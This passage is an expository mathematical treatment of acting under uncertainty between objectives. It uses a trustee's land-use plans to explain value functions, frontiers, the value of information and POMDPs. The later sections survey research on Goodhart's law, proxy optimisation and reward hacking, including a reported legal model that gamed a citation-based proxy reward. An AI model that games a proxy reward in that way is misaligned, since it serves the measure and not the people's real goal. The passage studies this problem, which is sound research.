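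V has a kink at each switching point. At p = 0.375 its slope jumps from −6 to 2, so it has no derivative there. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, give the general rule that V has a kink exactly where more than one action is optimal, counting lotteries as actions.

The trustee's problem is a counterexample to a claim by Kusari and How (2019), in *Predicting optimal value functions by interpolating reward functions*, that the optimal value always has a gradient in the weights if the rewards are finite. Their proof limits how fast the value can change, which rules out jumps but not kinks.

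Their practical method doesn't depend on the claim. In a small maze, they computed optimal values for six per-step rewards from 0 to −0.5 and used a statistical model to predict the values for other rewards. The mean squared error was below 0.001 for four rewards within that range and about 0.05 for −0.6, which is outside it.

The maximum steepness of V also limits how precise a credence needs to be. None of the trustee's lines is steeper than 10, so moving p by 0.1 changes V by at most 1. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) uses this kind of bound to justify calculating values on a finite grid of beliefs instead of at every belief.

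### Recovering the frontier from V

V and its slope reveal the value pair of the best policy. At p = 0.5, V is 7 and its slope is 2. Following this line to the right edge of the graph gives u1 = 7 + 0.5 × 2 = 8, and following it to the left edge gives u2 = 7 − 0.5 × 2 = 6. These are plan B's scores. In general,

u1 = V(p) + (1 − p)·slope and u2 = V(p) − p·slope.

Each straight piece of V corresponds to a corner of the frontier, and each kink corresponds to a straight edge. For example, at the 0.375 kink, B, C and every lottery between them are equally good.

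De Lara and Gossner express this relationship by describing V as a support function. The support function of a set gives, for each direction, how far the set extends that way. For the trustee, the direction is (p, 1 − p). At p = 0.5, no achievable pair lies beyond the line 0.5x + 0.5y = 7, and B lies on it. Every other credence gives another such line,

p·x + (1 − p)·y = V(p),

which the achievable set touches but does not cross. The pairs that lie on or below all these lines are the convex hull of the plans, together with every pair that is no better on either objective than some point in the hull. The undominated points of this region are the frontier with lotteries. Anyone who knows V at every credence can therefore draw the frontier, and anyone who has the frontier can compute V.

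We cannot tell from V what lies behind the frontier. De Lara and Gossner's example has two possible states and four actions, worth (3, 0), (2, 2), (0, 2.5) and (0, 0). If p is the probability of the second state, the first action is best up to p = 1/3, the second from there to 4/5, and the third above that. (A later passage in the paper mistakenly gives these points as 1/2 and 3/4.) Removing the fourth action would shrink the hull but leave V unchanged. Similarly, we could not tell from V whether the court had approved plan E.

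Harremoës (2017), in *Divergence and Sufficiency for Convex Optimization*, writes that the value function determines the closed convex hull of the actions. This is true only if the hull includes everything below the frontier because, as he also notes, removing dominated actions doesn't change the function. *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* (2025) is more exact because it replaces the decision problem with a closed convex set that is also "comprehensive", meaning that it contains every pair that is worse than some pair in it.

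Conversely, every continuous convex function of beliefs is the value function of some decision problem, so convexity is the only restriction on the shape of a continuous V. The decision problem can be constructed by treating every straight line that never rises above the function as an action. De Lara (2026) uses this construction in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* for a convex function that is the difference of two value functions.

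De Lara also uses the fact that value functions add when an agent makes two separate decisions whose utilities add. If the trustee had a second, identical estate under the same will, plan B would be best for both estates at p = 0.5, and V would be 14.

### What it costs not to know

Plan B's expected utility of 7 at p = 0.5 is an average, and the trustee will not receive it. B's expected utility is 8 if the landowner meant food and 6 if she meant wildlife, and both of these figures are also averages over whether the curlews nest.

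With a letter from the landowner, the trustee would score 10 either way, so at even odds ignorance costs 3 points in expectation. This cost is the shortfall,

L(p) = p·M1 + (1 − p)·M2 − V(p).

Tossing a coin between A and D is worse than knowing the contents of the will. A fully informed trustee would also choose A or D, but would always pick the plan that scores 10. The coin toss is unrelated to the will, so it picks that plan half the time and the plan that scores 0 the other half, for an expected utility of 5. Plan B is neither the best plan for food nor the best for wildlife, but its expected utility is 7, two points more than the coin toss and three fewer than full knowledge.

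The trustee's shortfall is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, where there is no doubt. Between them, it rises to 2.5 at p = 0.25 and 3.25 at 0.375, then falls to 3 at 0.5 and 2.5 at 0.75. The shortfall is greatest somewhat below p = 0.5 because B, the best compromise, gives up four points of wildlife but only two of food, so it is a better hedge when food is the likelier goal.

On the graph, the shortfall L(p) is the vertical gap between V and the straight line joining its ends. It is also the value of perfect information. De Lara and Gossner define the value of information as the average of V over the beliefs the agent may hold afterwards, minus V at the present belief. A letter that settled the question would move the trustee's credence to 1 with probability p and to 0 with probability 1 − p. Since V(1) = M1 and V(0) = M2, their formula gives L(p).

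### How large the shortfall can be

No policy scores more than M1 on the first objective or more than M2 on the second. So at every credence

V(p) ≤ p·M1 + (1 − p)·M2,

and the shortfall is never negative. If p is strictly between 0 and 1, it is zero only when a single policy attains both M1 and M2.

An upper limit on the shortfall requires an assumption about how bad each objective's best policy is for the other. Scale the objectives so that the best value of each is 1, and suppose that the policy that is best for one gives the other at least 0. Full knowledge is then worth 1 at any credence. The agent could always act as if U1 were certainly right, which is worth at least

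p·1 + (1 − p)·0 = p.

Acting as if U2 were certainly right is worth at least 1 − p. V(p) is therefore at least the larger of p and 1 − p, and subtracting this from 1 gives

L(p) ≤ min(p, 1 − p) ≤ 1/2.

An agent in doubt between two objectives can thus lose at most half of the utility it could have had, and less if one objective is much more likely than the other. An agent who is 90 per cent sure of one objective loses at most a tenth. Dividing the trustee's scores by 10 makes them satisfy the assumption, and the shortfall at even odds is then 0.3. The shortfall would reach the limit of 0.5 if the court had approved only A and D.

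With n objectives, scaled in the same way and with probabilities p1 to pn, the agent can pursue the most likely one and ignore the rest, which keeps the shortfall to at most 1 minus the largest probability. At least one of the probabilities is 1/n or more, so the shortfall is never more than 1 − 1/n. This bound is much weaker for many objectives than for two. If ten objectives are equally likely and each policy serves only one of them, the agent loses nine tenths of the achievable value.

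The limit on the shortfall depends heavily on the assumption about the other objective's score. If the only two policies are worth (1, −5) and (−5, 1), each is worth −2 at even odds, and the shortfall is 3. If the best policy for one objective can score as low as −k on the other, the same argument gives a limit of (1 + k)·min(p, 1 − p). An option to do nothing, worth (0, 0), would keep the shortfall from exceeding 1. Setting both best values to 1 is itself a judgement about how the two objectives compare, so "half" means half on that scale.

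### Acting on a wrong credence

The trustee may also misjudge p. Suppose the papers in the estate office support even odds, but the trustee remembers a remark the landowner once made about bread and settles on a credence of 0.8. At 0.8 plan A is best, so the trustee ploughs every field. At p = 0.5, plan A has an expected utility of 5 and plan B has 7, so the mistake lowers expected utility by 2.

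The policy that is best at a credence q has a line that touches V at q and never rises above it. If V has no kink at q, this line is the tangent. The loss from acting on q when p is the right credence is the height of V above the tangent, measured at p:

loss = V(p) − [V(q) + (p − q)·V′(q)],

where V′(q) is the slope of V at q. In the example, V(0.8) = 8 and the slope is 10, so the tangent's height at 0.5 is 8 − 0.3 × 10 = 5, and the loss is 7 − 5 = 2. The gap between a convex function and its tangent is called a Bregman divergence. Shah and colleagues apply the same formula to an agent that sticks with its earlier choice after new evidence has changed its belief.

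The loss is zero if q leads to the right plan, as any q between 0.375 and 0.75 does when p is 0.5, since it leads to B. The loss is also not symmetric. A trustee whose credence should be 0.8 but who acts on 0.5 chooses B, with an expected utility of 7.6, instead of A, with 8, and loses only 0.4.

The switching points account for the whole loss. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) describes a result of this kind that Schervish published in 1989. It treats a convex function of a probability as the value of a collection of yes-or-no decisions, each with its own threshold, and the function's second derivative gives the density of thresholds near each probability. The trustee's problem breaks up into three such decisions:

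- moving from D to C gains 3 points of food for 1 of wildlife, and is worthwhile when p is above 1/4;
- moving from C to B gains 5 for 3, and is worthwhile above 3/8;
- moving from B to A gains 2 for 6, and is worthwhile above 3/4.

The slope of V jumps by 4, 8 and 8 at these thresholds. When the credence is wrong, each threshold between p and q adds to the loss its jump times its distance from p. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, only the threshold at 0.75 lies between them, so the loss is 8 × 0.25 = 2. If q is 0.1 instead, the trustee wrongly declines the first two moves and loses 4 × 0.25 + 8 × 0.125 = 2.

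The same mathematics shows how to pay an adviser for an honest probability. Suppose the trustee acts on the adviser's figure, and the court pays the adviser whatever the trustee's plan scores on the right objective. The adviser maximises their expected payment by reporting their real credence, but any other figure that leads to the same plan does equally well. An adviser with a credence of 0.5 could therefore report 0.7 and expect the same payment. *Learning Against Nature* cites Leonard Savage's 1971 result that an honest report is the only best one only if the payment derives from a strictly convex function, which has no straight pieces.

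When V is smooth, every error in the credence an agent acts on lowers expected utility, but a small error lowers it very little. On the quarter disc, an agent at p = 0.5 loses about 0.14 by acting on 0.6 and about 0.51 by acting on 0.7, so doubling the error nearly quadruples the loss.

At q = 0.75 the trustee is indifferent between A and B, so the loss from acting on that credence depends on how the tie is broken. If the right credence is 0.5, choosing A loses 2 and choosing B loses nothing. Harremoës assigns the smaller loss in such cases, and shows that his measure is a true Bregman divergence only if V has no kinks. With kinks, it can make a wrong belief look better than the right one. In his example, one action is worth 1 in the first of two states and −1 in the second, and the other action is worth the reverse. If the second state has probability 2/3, acting on that belief has an expected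 loss of 2/3 relative to knowing the state, but the measure assigns no loss to acting on even odds. This is because the definition breaks the tie separately in each state, always in favour of the right action, which a real agent could not do without knowing the state.

The problem disappears if the loss is assigned to an action rather than a belief. Harremoës proves that an action's expected loss relative to full knowledge is then always the sum of two parts, the loss of the best action at the right credence and the extra loss from not choosing it. A trustee who runs A at even odds gets 5 points less in expectation than one with full knowledge. Three of these points are the shortfall, which no choice of plan could have avoided, and two come from the mistaken credence.

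*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applies this split to AI agents built on language models. The researchers estimate the probability an agent assigns to each possible state and the value it places on each action, then compare its choice with the best action under those estimates. The loss from choosing a worse action is the belief-action gap, and the other part of the split is the expected value of perfect information. The algebra is the same as in the trustee's case, although the trustee's action fitted a mistaken belief and the agent's action doesn't fit its own belief.

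They also measure the agent's uncertainty by its entropy, which for two possibilities is highest at even odds. Higher entropy does not always mean a larger shortfall. The trustee's shortfall peaks at a credence of 0.375, not 0.5, and if one plan were best for both food and wildlife, the shortfall would be zero however uncertain the trustee was.

### The same function over changing beliefs

Engineers and computer scientists use the same function for agents that act repeatedly in a world they can't fully see. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the world is in a hidden state that may change at each step. The agent receives imperfect observations, and its belief is a probability for each possible state. Smallwood and Sondik proved in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973) that with finitely many steps left, the best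 expected payoff is a piecewise linear, convex function of the belief. They illustrated the result with a machine whose internal condition the operator cannot inspect.

The reason is the same as for the trustee. A complete plan for the remaining steps has a fixed expected payoff from each hidden state, so its value is linear in the belief, and there are finitely many such plans. If the process never ends, the function is still convex but may not have finitely many linear pieces.

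White and Kim's translation treats the true objective as a hidden state, which makes the trustee's V a special case of a POMDP's value function. Roijers and colleagues note that the graphs for the two kinds of problem look alike and differ only in what the horizontal axis means. They add that the translation works in only one direction, because not every POMDP corresponds to a problem with several objectives. The trustee's credence never changes, whereas in a general POMDP the agent's observations give it information about the hidden state and so change its belief as it acts.

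Convexity helps bound V when the number of plans grows too fast to list them all. Suppose the trustee has found that D is best at p = 0, with V = 10, and that B is best at p = 0.5, with V = 7, but has not yet looked at C. At p = 0.3, D is worth 7 and B is worth 6.6, so V is at least 7. By convexity, V is at most 8.2, the height of the straight line between the two known values. The true value is 7.2, which plan C achieves.

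*Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) proves that interpolating in this way between beliefs on a grid always gives an upper bound. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes SARSOP, an algorithm that maintains lower and upper bounds on the optimal value and has found that value when the bounds meet.

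Other methods keep only a limited set of lines. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) is about computer models that run alongside a physical system and accumulate errors. Its planner calculates values at a sample of beliefs that includes certainty about each state, even splits between two or three states, and random points. It then takes the action whose line is highest at the current belief.

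In *Convex Is Back*, Koutas, Hettegger and colleagues (2025) build convexity into neural networks that learn the value function. One version restricts the network's weights so that its output is always convex. Three others penalize the network during training when its output violates convexity at sampled beliefs, and differ in how they test for violations. The researchers expected faster learning and better performance in conditions unlike those in training.

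The first expectation did not hold on Tiger, a simple test problem. With the best settings for each method, convexity made no difference to learning, because most agents found the optimal policy. In a search over 200 settings per method, with perfectly accurate observations, 193 of the ordinary networks found the optimal policy, but only 68 of the networks that had to be convex did. The three versions of the penalty succeeded 183, 178 and 69 times.

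The advantage Koutas and colleagues report is mainly in unfamiliar conditions. An agent that trains on Tiger with perfectly accurate observations only holds beliefs of 0.5 or 1, so it never learns which belief between them should make it change its action. An ordinary network can assign any values to the beliefs in between, but a convex network's values there must lie on or below the straight line joining its values at 0.5 and 1.

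## How the frontier's shape decides between compromise and specialisation

At even odds, plan B is worth 7 to the trustee, while the specialised plans A and D are each worth 5. If the frontier ran straight from A to D, no compromise could be worth more than 5.

A simple family of curves shows how much the shape matters. Scale both objectives to run from 0 to 1, and suppose the frontier is

u1^a + u2^a = 1,

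where the positive number a sets the shape. The frontier is a straight line when a = 1 and a quarter circle when a = 2. Larger values push it out towards the ideal point (1, 1), and values below 1 dent it.

At p = 0.5, no point on the curve beats the midpoint when a is at least 1. Both scores at the midpoint equal 2^(−1/a), so V(0.5) = 2^(−1/a). When a is below 1, the midpoint is worse than either end, and V(0.5) stays at 0.5.

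| a | Frontier | V(0.5) | Best value pair at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Dented | 0.50 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | Straight | 0.50 | (1, 0) |
| 1.1 | Slightly bowed out | 0.53 | (0.99, 0.02) |
| 2 | Quarter circle | 0.71 | (0.83, 0.55) |
| 4 | Strongly bowed out | 0.84 | (0.89, 0.78) |
| 10 | Almost square | 0.93 | (0.95, 0.91) |

An agent that knew the right objective would score 1. At even odds, an uncertain agent falls short of that by 0.5 on the straight frontier and by 0.07 when a = 10. The frontier in the trustee's problem is close to the quarter circle. With the scores divided by 10, plan B is at (0.8, 0.6), exactly on the circle, and plan C is just inside it.

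### Splitting a budget

These shapes arise when two objectives share a budget. Suppose the agent spends a share x of its money on U1 and the rest on U2. With linear returns, each objective's score equals its share of the money, so the frontier is straight. The expected utility is

p·x + (1 − p)·(1 − x) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·x.

When p is above 0.5, every extra pound for U1 raises expected utility by the same amount, so the agent should spend everything on U1. When p is below 0.5, it should spend everything on U2, and at exactly 0.5 all splits give the same expected utility.

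With square-root returns, u1 = √x and u2 = √(1 − x). The squares of the scores add up to 1, which makes the frontier a quarter circle. The first pounds now achieve more than the last, since a quarter of the budget buys half of the best score. At the best split, moving a pound either way makes no difference:

p / (2√x) = (1 − p) / (2√(1 − x)), so x = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

At p = 0.6 the agent spends 69 per cent of the budget on U1. This gives values of 0.83 for U1 and 0.55 for U2, for an expected utility of 0.72, compared with 0.6 for spending everything on U1. At p = 0.9 it spends 99 per cent on U1, and the value for U2 is still 0.11.

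More generally, returns of x^(1/a) produce the curve with exponent a. If a is above 1, the best policy satisfies

u1/u2 = (p / (1 − p))^(1/(a − 1)).

At p = 0.6 the odds are 1.5 to 1, and on the quarter circle the scores have the same ratio. When a = 1.1 the formula raises the odds to the tenth power, so the ratio of the scores is about 58 to 1. A mild preference therefore leads to near-total specialisation when the frontier is nearly straight.

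Square-root returns are unusual because the marginal return grows without limit as spending on an objective approaches zero, so the agent funds both objectives whenever it has any doubt. If the score is instead the base-2 logarithm of 1 + x, the best share for U1 is 3p − 1 for credences between one third and two thirds, and above two thirds the agent spends everything on U1. The trustee likewise switches to pure cropping above a credence of 0.75.

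The shape also determines how far a small error in the credence moves the best value pair. On the straight frontier, moving p from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the best pair from (0, 1) to (1, 0). On the quarter circle, it changes from (0.69, 0.72) to (0.72, 0.69). The expected loss is small in both cases. An agent on the straight frontier that acts on 0.51 when it should act on 0.49 loses only 0.02 in expected utility, but if U2 is the right objective, it scores 0 instead of 1.

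### Dented frontiers

Returns can also increase, as when birds breed only on a marsh above a certain size. If each score is the square of its share of the budget, an even split is worth (0.25, 0.25), and the frontier is dented, with a = 0.5. Tossing a coin and spending the whole budget on the objective it picks is worth (0.5, 0.5) in expectation. Such lotteries replace the dent with a straight line, as they do at plan E, but they don't raise V, which is the larger of p and 1 − p.

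An agent that acts repeatedly can get the same result by randomising its individual actions. The proof in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. Total reward and total cost are both linear in these frequencies. Averaging two policies' frequencies therefore gives the frequencies of a third policy, whose reward and cost lie on the straight line between theirs. If the policy with the most reward exceeds a limit on cost, the best permitted policy must reach that limit exactly, because mixing a little of the highest-reward policy into any policy below the limit would raise its reward and still respect the limit.

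### Armstrong's defence of specialising

In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Stuart Armstrong argues that on a straight frontier, a credence of 50.1 per cent in one objective is enough to justify pursuing it alone, a conclusion many people find disturbing. The title refers to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. "Goodharting" here means pursuing one candidate objective at the expense of whatever else might matter.

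Armstrong imagines a robot on a row of three squares. Each turn it can move one square or stay put. One reward function, U_L, gives a point for every turn on the left square, and the other, U_R, gives a point for every turn on the right. The robot has a credence of 50.1 per cent in U_L and 49.9 per cent in U_R, and it has no way to learn more. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

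He then considers an agent that cares only about U_R. Before the agent knows the robot's credences, it thinks U_R is equally likely to be the more or the less probable reward. If the robot pursues the more probable reward, the agent expects half a point per turn in the long run. If the robot walks back and forth, it spends every second turn in the centre and earns U_R only a quarter of a point per turn. Longer stays at each end waste fewer turns, but the average remains below half a point. The agent would therefore approve of specialising, and would object only after learning that U_R was the less probable reward.

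Armstrong notes that the agent would approve just as much beforehand if the robot pursued the less likely reward, or one chosen at random. The reason to follow the likelier reward is that the credence is evidence about which is right. The argument also needs a frontier that doesn't bow outward. On the quarter circle, an agent that cares about only one objective expects 0.5 if the robot specialises in one of the two at random, and 0.71 if it compromises.

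### Where the defence breaks down

Armstrong thinks people fear Goodharting because they know things about their objectives that the robot example leaves out. One mistake is to pursue the most probable objective instead of the weighted sum. This makes no difference for the robot, whose rewards exclude each other and are equally easy to earn, but it does for the trustee. At p = 0.6, food is the likelier goal and plan A serves it best, but A has an expected utility of 6 and B has 7.2.

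The right objective may also get too little credence. A learning process that favours simple hypotheses will tend to cause this error, because real human goals are complicated. Armstrong considers this the hardest problem on his list. In the extreme case, the right objective is not among the candidates. A bowed-out frontier gives some protection against a moderate error. If U2 is right but has a credence of only 0.3, it scores 0 on the straight frontier and 0.39 on the quarter circle, but at a credence of 0.1 it scores only 0.11 on the quarter circle.

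An agent may neglect an objective because it is hard to optimise. Suppose returns are linear, but the whole budget achieves only half as much for U2 as for U1. The agent will spend nothing on U2 unless its credence in U2 is above two thirds. When there are many candidate objectives, Armstrong expects the agent to focus on a few that are easy to satisfy and not too improbable, much as an auction tends to go to a bidder who has overestimated the prize. He would rescale the objectives to prevent this, but grants that every standard method introduces some distortion.

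Armstrong then gives the robot's rewards diminishing returns, so that after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1). He also discounts later turns slightly. The robot's best policy now visits both squares infinitely often, as long as neither credence is zero. But the returns diminish very slowly. With natural logarithms, and ignoring the turn lost in the centre, a robot with a credence of 0.9 in U_L stays on the left for about 3,000 turns before it first goes right. At 0.99 it stays for more than 10^42 turns, by which time discounting has made the right square's reward almost worthless.

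A commenter objected that it is hard to infer exactly how fast returns diminish, and that in an average over several possible rates, the functions that diminish slowest would probably dominate. Armstrong again proposed rescaling.

Finally, Armstrong adds squares that affect both rewards. In one version, two new squares are worth (0.7, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.7) per turn. The frontier now bows outward, and a robot with 50.1 per cent credence in U_L settles on the first new square, where it expects 0.60 points per turn instead of the 0.501 it would expect on the pure left square. It chooses the pure left square only when its credence in U_L exceeds 62.5 per cent. In the other version, the new squares are worth (1.5, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1.5). The frontier is a straight line between them, so the robot goes to one of them and accepts a loss if the other reward is right.

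Armstrong expects the second pattern when objectives are antagonistic, as with keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering. Objectives that merely compete for resources are less of a problem. If the best policy for each objective is bad enough for the other, even doing nothing becomes a compromise worth choosing. In the earlier example with policies worth (1, −5) and (−5, 1), an agent that can also do nothing should do so when its credence in the first objective is between one sixth and five sixths.

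Armstrong first called the antagonistic case "negative-sum", but corrected the text after a commenter under the essay pointed out that its squares have a higher total (1.4) than those in the friendlier case (1.2). The same commenter then proposed that, in general, extreme policies need strong beliefs on a bowed-out frontier, whereas moderate beliefs are enough on a straight or dented one. A real frontier may have both kinds of region, as the trustee's does without lotteries. At p = 0.375, its dent at E makes the trustee jump from C to B, but its outward bulge keeps the trustee away from A and D.

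The commenter also explained Armstrong's conditions in terms of the frontier. Following only the most likely objective pushes the agent to one end of the frontier, and a low credence in the right objective pushes it towards the wrong end. Leaving out diminishing returns makes the frontier look straighter or more dented than it is. Armstrong liked the picture but thought that rescaling didn't belong in it. The commenter replied that rescaling affects the best policy in the same way as changing the credences.

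### A missing third objective

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski disputes Armstrong's earlier claim that an agent can overcome Goodhart's law by properly accounting for its uncertainty about the objective. He argues that a weighted average of slightly wrong objectives is just another slightly wrong objective, and he questions why it would be safe to optimise hard. Averaging encourages hedging only weakly, so the agent will still do something terrible for one objective in exchange for a moderate gain on many others. An objective's weight sets the rate at which the agent trades it against the rest, but doesn't reserve it any share of the resources. On Demski's first-pass analysis, the right objective needs more than half of the weight to be guaranteed any consideration.

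A short calculation confirms this threshold for objectives scaled from 0 to 1. Let w be the credence in the right objective, u its score under the chosen policy, and v the score of the other. The agent could pursue the right objective alone and expect at least w, so the policy it chooses must satisfy

w·u + (1 − w)·v ≥ w.

Since v is at most 1, u must be at least 2 − 1/w. This guarantees a score of at least one third at w = 0.6 and at least two thirds at w = 0.75, but guarantees nothing when w is 0.5 or below. The same bound holds if v is an average over many rival objectives.

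Armstrong replied in the comments that the threshold applies only if the right objective is roughly linear in resources. If running out of some key ingredient causes steep losses, the agent will usually preserve some of it. Demski agreed that a guarantee needs further assumptions but was reluctant to make them about resources. He thought it more promising to assume that candidate objectives learnt from the same evidence will largely agree, which would make it hard to satisfy some and completely fail the others.

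His own example has an agent with equal credence in two goals, maximising paperclips and maximising staples. The agent has no reason to make half of each. It might design an object that serves as both, but if that object takes much more material than a plain clip or staple, the agent will gamble on one of the two. The frontier here is again straight or dented. Demski mentions that maximising a weighted product of the scores, with the credences as exponents, would never reduce any objective to zero. On the straight frontier, this rule gives each objective a share equal to its credence. At p = 0.6, it yields an expected utility of 0.52, compared with 0.6 from specialising.

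If exactly one of two known objectives is right and the credence is sound, Demski's objection has little force. U2 may score nothing even if it is the right objective, but the expected utility already includes that loss. Demski accepts that maximising the expectation is the best strategy if the true objective comes from the agent's probability distribution, but he doubts that any agent's distribution is that good.

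His objection matters much more when the right objective is missing from the list. Suppose the budget example with linear returns has a third objective, which requires both kinds of spending and scores twice the smaller share. If the evidence supports credences of 0.5 in U1, 0.35 in U2 and 0.15 in the third, an even split is worth 0.575 and spending everything on U1 is worth 0.5. An agent that has never thought of the third objective divides its credence 59 to 41 between U1 and U2. The frontier for those two is straight and doesn't show that an even split would be better, so the agent spends everything on U1 and scores zero on the third objective.

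Armstrong's main illustration of diminishing returns is a universe with twice as much friendship but no fun, which he writes is not as good as an ideal one. If friendship alone or fun alone were the right objective, losing the other would not make the universe worse. The example is convincing because readers hold a third objective, under which both matter.

A commenter on Demski's essay suggested that the right objective need not be on the list, provided that some listed objective would veto each plan the right one would veto. In a weighted sum, however, no objective has a veto. Demski observed in the same discussion that the other objectives can outweigh one that counts strongly against a plan.

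### Certainty about an incomplete objective

An agent may also be certain of an objective that covers only part of what matters. Suppose the true utility is u1 + u2, but the agent acts as if p were 1 and maximises u1. This does no harm on the straight frontier, where the total is 1 everywhere, but on the quarter circle the agent gets a total of 1 when it could have had 1.41. The loss comes from the frontier's outward curve, which also makes compromise attractive to an uncertain agent.

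*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this situation with any number of attributes. A human always prefers more of each attribute, but a robot receives a proxy utility function that depends on only some of them. Every attribute uses up a common resource and has a minimum value. The robot changes the world step by step until the proxy reaches its maximum.

If the process converges, it drives every attribute that the proxy leaves out to its lowest value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it and use the freed resource to increase an attribute that the proxy includes.

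This need not be bad for the human. For their main theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the feasible states above any given level of true utility form a compact set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than that level. Then, for any proxy and any level of utility, true utility eventually falls to that level or below if some attribute the proxy omits can go low enough. They also prove the converse, that without compactness there is some proxy for which this does not happen.

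A form of diminishing returns is sufficient for compactness. The sensitivity of an attribute is the extra utility from an increase in it, divided by the extra resource the increase uses. This sensitivity must never rise as the attribute grows, and it must tend to zero. The condition also requires that utility and resource use each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and that every increase use at least some minimum amount of the resource per unit.

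The paper's example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the system optimises the proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens when the proxy uses any other pair of attributes. An even split would give each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, optimising the sum of any two gives 7.07 for each of those and zero for the others, for a total of 14.1.

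In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth makes two objections to the compactness condition. The first is that the condition is too weak to show that a proxy does harm in any actual case, because the theorem needs a sufficiently low floor. In his example, true utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with neither x nor y negative. Optimising the proxy always leads to x of about 4.25 and y = 0. True utility therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the starting point is (3, 3), but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it is (2, 2), although compactness holds in both cases.

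The condition is also too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. This preserves the ranking of states, so the proxy still leads to the same inferior corner, but compactness no longer holds.

He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum, so fully optimising the proxy can't give the best result. Actual Balance requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves the world worse than it was. The start at (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance, but the start at (2, 2) does not. These conditions fit the cases better, but they come closer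 to assuming the conclusion, because they assume that the neglected attribute matters enough. Like the original theorem, they concern only where the process ends and don't show how soon the harm begins.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies: holding the unmentioned attributes constant and having the human replace the proxy at regular intervals. If the human does both and always builds the proxy from the most and least sensitive attributes, the process converges to the best feasible state, assuming well-behaved utility and constraint functions. Neth replies that this requires someone to measure every attribute and the true utility, but the proxy was used because nobody could. Holding an attribute constant can also do damage. For example, a robot that had to keep a growing tree at its present height would have to keep cutting it. Neth more modestly suggests stopping when things get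 worse, though someone would still have to notice that they had.

### The route to the end of the frontier

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why true reward often rises before it falls as an agent optimises a proxy. In problems with finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures of all policies form a convex solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies without randomness. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. The agent starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away, both rewards increase. When the agent reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, and the true reward may then fall.

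The trustee's plans illustrate this in two dimensions. Suppose food and wildlife really count equally, but the trustee starts from plan E and tries to raise only the food score, using lotteries for the intermediate steps. The total rises from 12 to 13.3 at (6.33, 7), where the trustee reaches the edge between B and C. Moving along this edge to B raises it to 14. Moving from B to A then gains two points of food but loses six of wildlife, which lowers the total to 10.

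The proxy's gain per unit of distance also shrinks, from 1 to 0.86 and then to 0.32. Karwowski and colleagues base a stopping rule on this. If the true reward's direction is at most θ degrees from the proxy's, the agent should stop when a proxy of length 1 gains less than the sine of θ per unit of distance. Food alone is 45 degrees away from an equal weighting of food and wildlife, and the sine of 45 degrees is 0.71, so the trustee stops at B, where the gain drops to 0.32. A more cautious trustee who allowed for 60 degrees would stop at (6.33, 7) and miss the last improvement.

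They tested the account on grid worlds, a cliff-walking task, randomly generated problems and tree-shaped ones. For each problem they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending it with the other in varying proportions. Across 30,400 data points, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. This rate depends on how they drew the rewards, so it doesn't show how often a carefully designed proxy fails. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the size and type of problem. The rule also needs a reliable limit on the angle, and if that limit is too low, it no longer protects against these falls.

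Later work extends both the remedy and the diagnosis. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a worst-case reward constructed from estimates of how often the policy takes each action in each state. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies the Goodhart effect by its strength, without assuming any particular kind of learning. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the deciding factor in such results is how common extreme values of the goal are relative to extreme discrepancies between proxy and goal. Optimising the proxy remains useful if extreme values of the goal are more common, but it becomes useless and then harmful as extreme discrepancies become relatively more common. The proofs cover only specific families of probability distributions.

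*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that maximises a proxy for the true reward. A sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward. With any smaller amount, some proxy still improves on the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. In the trustee's illustration, such a limit would stop the process somewhere between E and B.

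*Better Call Reward* (2026) found a different pattern when it trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. The two had almost no correlation, so raising the proxy reward neither helped nor hurt the true reward. If the model had needed to give up legal quality to add citations, the true reward would have fallen, as the trustee's total does between B and A.

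## Why a credence needs a common scale

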